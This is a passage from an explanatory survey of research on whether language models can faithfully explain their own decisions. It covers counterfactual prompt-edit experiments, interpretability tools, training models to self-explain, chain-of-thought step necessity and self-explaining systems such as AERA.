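Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their program, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out an unexpected behaviour in the responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

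In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max", then adds "min", so the inputs 10 and 2 give a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", this mistake occurred only once in 30 responses. Gemma evidently relied on the input names rather than the arithmetic. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when "I'm hooked on" became "I love".

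Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. One answers questions about the activity, another describes it in ordinary language, and the third splits it into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an edit would change a behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less.

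None of the tools made Opus more accurate than it was from reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs nearly always contained both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but the tool that writes descriptions explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Like someone reading a full printout, Opus had the relevant items but still had to work out which had caused what.

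Opus could read Gemma's activity but not change it, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The finding therefore doesn't cover methods that change activity, such as ablation. It does suggest caution about using read-only tools to find out why a model did something when no experiment can check the answer.

### Training models to explain themselves

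Researchers have also tried to train models to explain their own decisions more accurately. Most of this work relied on planted hints, and the improvement did not always carry over to other tests. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that raised performance by 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues instead trained two Qwen models on the experiments from CHIVE. After a conversation, the model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether renaming the function's inputs would have changed its description. Both models became much better at this, including on conversations from a source they had not trained on. They also became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although their training had not targeted hints. After training, they were about as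 good as Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The larger model's accuracy in attributing its answer to a planted hint when the hint had caused it rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The smaller model did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

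Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. A model with privileged access to its own decisions should predict them better than another model given the same training, but neither Qwen nor Llama did.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reached a different conclusion. In its main experiment, models learned to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity, with descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia as the correct answers. They then used privileged access to describe features that were not in the training data. This may be easier than explaining a decision, because the model is given a piece of its own activity in a form it already processes. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the same study found privileged access when models predicted the effect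 of removing a hint, so the difference between the tasks can't fully explain the different conclusions.

### Swapping the cause inside the explanation

All these tests compare what a model writes with what it does. Eftekharizadeh argues that they can't show whether the computation that produces an explanation uses the cause of the model's answer. If an explanation doesn't mention the expert, the computation may not have used the expert's advice, or the advice may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. A mention is also ambiguous, because the sentence about the expert is still in the prompt and the model could repeat it without any information about what determined its answer.

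Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes a stricter standard. Suppose the expert named option X, the model chose X, and it is now explaining that choice. We change the model's internal activity so that it represents the expert as having named a different option, X′, but keep its answer as X. If the explanation depends on what the expert said, it should move towards the one the model would have given if the prompt had named X′. As a control, we make a similar change that carries no information about the expert's choice. If that moves the explanation just as much, the first result is not evidence that the model used what the expert said.

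In symbols:

Specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

I_C is the intervention that swaps the cue, and I₀ is the matched neutral one. Δ measures how far next-word probabilities move in the expected direction. A value of 1 means the intervention had as much effect as changing the expert's answer in the prompt, and 0 means it had no effect.

We can claim that a model's explanation had access to the cause only if the model passes this test, the two changes are about the same size, and the swap alters nothing else that could explain the result. If the model fails, we can conclude only that access is "not established", because the cue might affect the explanation by a route that the test missed.

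Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to three common kinds of evidence:

- **A few important parts.** Researchers often look for a small set of components that carry most of an effect. In one test on the explaining computation, the top components recovered only 1.85 times as much of the effect as random components of the same type, short of the factor of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance.
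- **Copied activity.** Copying activity from the answering computation into the explaining one moved the explanation by 0.194. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named another option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting *some* activity, whatever the expert had said.
- **A readable signal.** The expert's choice was easy to read from the models' activity (an R² of about 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect). Eftekharizadeh then changed the activity along the direction that encoded it. The neutral comparison used a direction found in the same way from scrambled labels.

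The readable signal was the main test, and none of the three original models passed it. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was about 0.01% as large as that of changing the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, at 0.28%, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it. Comparing the real direction only with an ordinary random one would not have revealed this problem, because the real direction clearly outperformed the random one.

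A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, with an effect of about 0.05%. But the cue swap changed its activity roughly three to twelve times as much as the neutral interventions did, so the size of the change may explain the result. In every model, the swap also both changed which option the expert had named and made the expert disagree with the answer under discussion.

The models' explanations may still have used the cue, because Eftekharizadeh changed only one direction at one position in small models, and the expert's sentence in the prompt was still available when the models produced their explanations. The experiment does show how easily researchers can mistake a signal they can read for one the model uses, as with the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model did not need for addition.

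### Which written steps were needed?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model reads these steps as it produces the answer, so they can help cause the answer and not just explain it afterward. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Pearl's two probabilities to find out which steps matter.

They define the probability of sufficiency (PS) of a whole chain of steps as the chance that a model that got the answer wrong would have got it right with that chain. The probability of necessity (PN) of a single step is the chance that a correct answer would have become wrong if a faulty step had replaced that step and the model had rewritten the later steps to follow from the faulty one.

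Their method for shortening a chain works as follows:

1. Check that the full chain leads to the correct answer. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Take out one step and everything after it, and have a model write several new continuations that don't repeat the missing material.
3. Have a model judge whether each continuation is sound and reaches the correct answer.
4. Subtract the average judgement from 1. A score near 1 means that the continuations usually failed, so the step was needed. Discard the step if its score is below a chosen threshold, and go on to the next.

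One of the questions was 99² + 99 + 1. Suppose a model first works out that 99² is 9,801, then adds 99 and 1 to get 9,901. The first step is not necessary, because a new continuation could get the same answer by calculating 99 × 100 + 1.

The table shows the results when Qwen-2.5-72B wrote both the original chains and the replacements:

| Test | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
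|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.1 | 2.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 3.7 | 3.0 | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 9.2 | 5.1 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

The method removed three quarters of the steps in school problems but almost none in competition problems. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the model would do better on new questions, because the method needs the correct answer to work. Yu and colleagues also used the shortened chains as examples in prompts and as training data, and report that models then produced shorter reasoning without losing accuracy.

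A step that the method discards may still have produced the answer in the original run. The model could have reached 9,901 by squaring 99, even though another route was available, as with Maya's loan. The method also can't explain why a model made a mistake, because it measures only what a correct answer needs.

Some models do part of their reasoning in internal activity that they never turn into words. Researchers had found patterns in these hidden "thoughts" that looked like a search through several possible paths. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found much the same patterns in a comparison model that did not feed each thought into the next, the mechanism that supposedly produced them. When they removed the thoughts from a small model called Coconut, its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, but its accuracy on puzzles about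 finding a path through a network barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%. A variant with a different training schedule did better at arithmetic without its thoughts (39.1%) than with them (30.8%).

### Systems built to explain themselves

Thórisson's approach is to build systems that store causes in a form they can inspect. Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, claims that "explanation generation is a fundamental and necessary process" for any system that learns about many different things without a teacher, even if the system never explains anything to anyone else.

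Thórisson argues that a learner facing something unfamiliar must form hypotheses by working out which parts of its existing knowledge might account for what it observes. Some of these hypotheses will conflict, so the learner must weigh the reasons for and against each one. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such reasons an explanation, and concludes that this kind of learning can't happen without explanations.

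Whether an AI system is explaining depends largely on how broadly we define explanation. Thórisson allows the evidence and the weighing of it to be implicit, and by that standard a neural network that gradually corrects its predictions might also be explaining. He also claims that a general learner must represent causes explicitly and be able to examine its own knowledge. These claims are easier to test, but he supports them with arguments rather than an experiment comparing systems with and without these abilities.

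*Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis that Thórisson supervised, lists four things a system needs to explain itself: causal knowledge, the ability to inspect and revise that knowledge, estimates of how confident it should be, and reasoning. Rörbeck considered four designs and examined two closely, Thórisson's AERA and Pei Wang's NARS.

In the AERA example, a simulated robot arm is holding a cube and has to move a sphere. The arm can move, grab or release. One of AERA's causal models predicts that if the hand is empty and in the same place as an object, a command to grab will leave the hand holding the object. AERA plans backwards from its goal. To get the sphere to position 15, it may set a subgoal of having the hand at position 0, and then issue the command "move hand by −25".

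AERA can use the same links to explain the command, much as MYCIN used its tree of goals to answer WHY. But MYCIN's rules came from people, while AERA can learn its models from what it observes. AERA's explanation is also faithful in a way that a language model's may not be, because AERA used those links to choose the command.

Rörbeck found the links with a program that displays AERA's models and predictions. AERA did not select an answer by itself, but Rörbeck thought it "quite conceivable" that it could learn to do so if someone gave it that goal.

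NARS stores statements such as "a robin is a bird", each with one number for how often it has proved true and another for how much evidence supports it. It can also record that one event tends to follow another, and answer questions about what comes before a given event. Rörbeck acknowledges that a statement about sequence isn't necessarily causal. If NARS had recorded that the barometer fell before it rained, it could give the barometer as its answer to what brings rain.

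By 2023, Thórisson's group was describing AERA as an implemented system that could explain its own behaviour and what it had learned. In *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation*, Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024) proposed adding arguments for and against each plan. In their example, a thirsty agent walking to a water hole sees a dark shape that might be a snake. A snake would block the path, so the agent throws a stone to see whether the shape moves. If asked why, the agent can answer that if the shape stays still, it is not a snake, and the agent can carry on to the water.

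That explanation is selective and gives a purpose as well as a cause. But the example illustrates a design, and AERA could not yet handle conflicting goals or competing ways of reaching a goal. Eberding and colleagues had adapted existing software to draw argument graphs in AERA's notation, but were still connecting it to AERA. Thompson and Thórisson (2024) describe that work in *ABA Argument Graphs with Constraints*, a two-page report.

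These tasks are tiny compared with the conversations in CHIVE. The arm has three commands and two objects to deal with. AERA's television interviews were more complicated, but AERA did not have to explain itself in them. Neither Rörbeck nor Eberding and colleagues tested whether AERA's explanations help anyone predict its behaviour, so we can't yet compare it with language models on that measure.

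### Can neural networks represent causes?

Rörbeck says that neural networks learn only associations between variables and therefore can't explain anything. Thórisson suggests more cautiously that their decisions may be hard to explain in large part because they can't represent causal relations.

This is partly true of a network that only observes. In Pearl's example of the crooked bookie, no one can tell from records of bets and wins, however many there are, whether the bet affects the result. But that is because the records lack the necessary information, and AERA would face the same limit if it could only watch. A language model's training text also includes reports of experiments, computer programs and descriptions of mechanisms.

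Neural networks can represent causal structure. Researchers have swapped variables inside trained networks and obtained the outputs that a causal model predicted, and the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on short stretches of planetary orbits formed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

The evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that a network can contain a cause without being able to retrieve it when asked. AERA keeps the chain of goals that led to a command, while a language model has to produce its explanation with a further computation, which may not draw on the one that produced its answer. Qwen3-1.7B's answers depended heavily on the expert's advice, but it hardly ever reported that influence. Training can narrow this gap, since the models trained on CHIVE's experiments learned to judge which changes would have altered their answers.

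AERA's advantage is also limited to explaining its own decisions, and doesn't extend to explaining how the world works. Suppose it had wrongly learned that the arm must touch the cube before it can lift the sphere. Its record would correctly explain why it had reached for the cube, but anyone who used that record to learn how spheres are lifted would learn something false.
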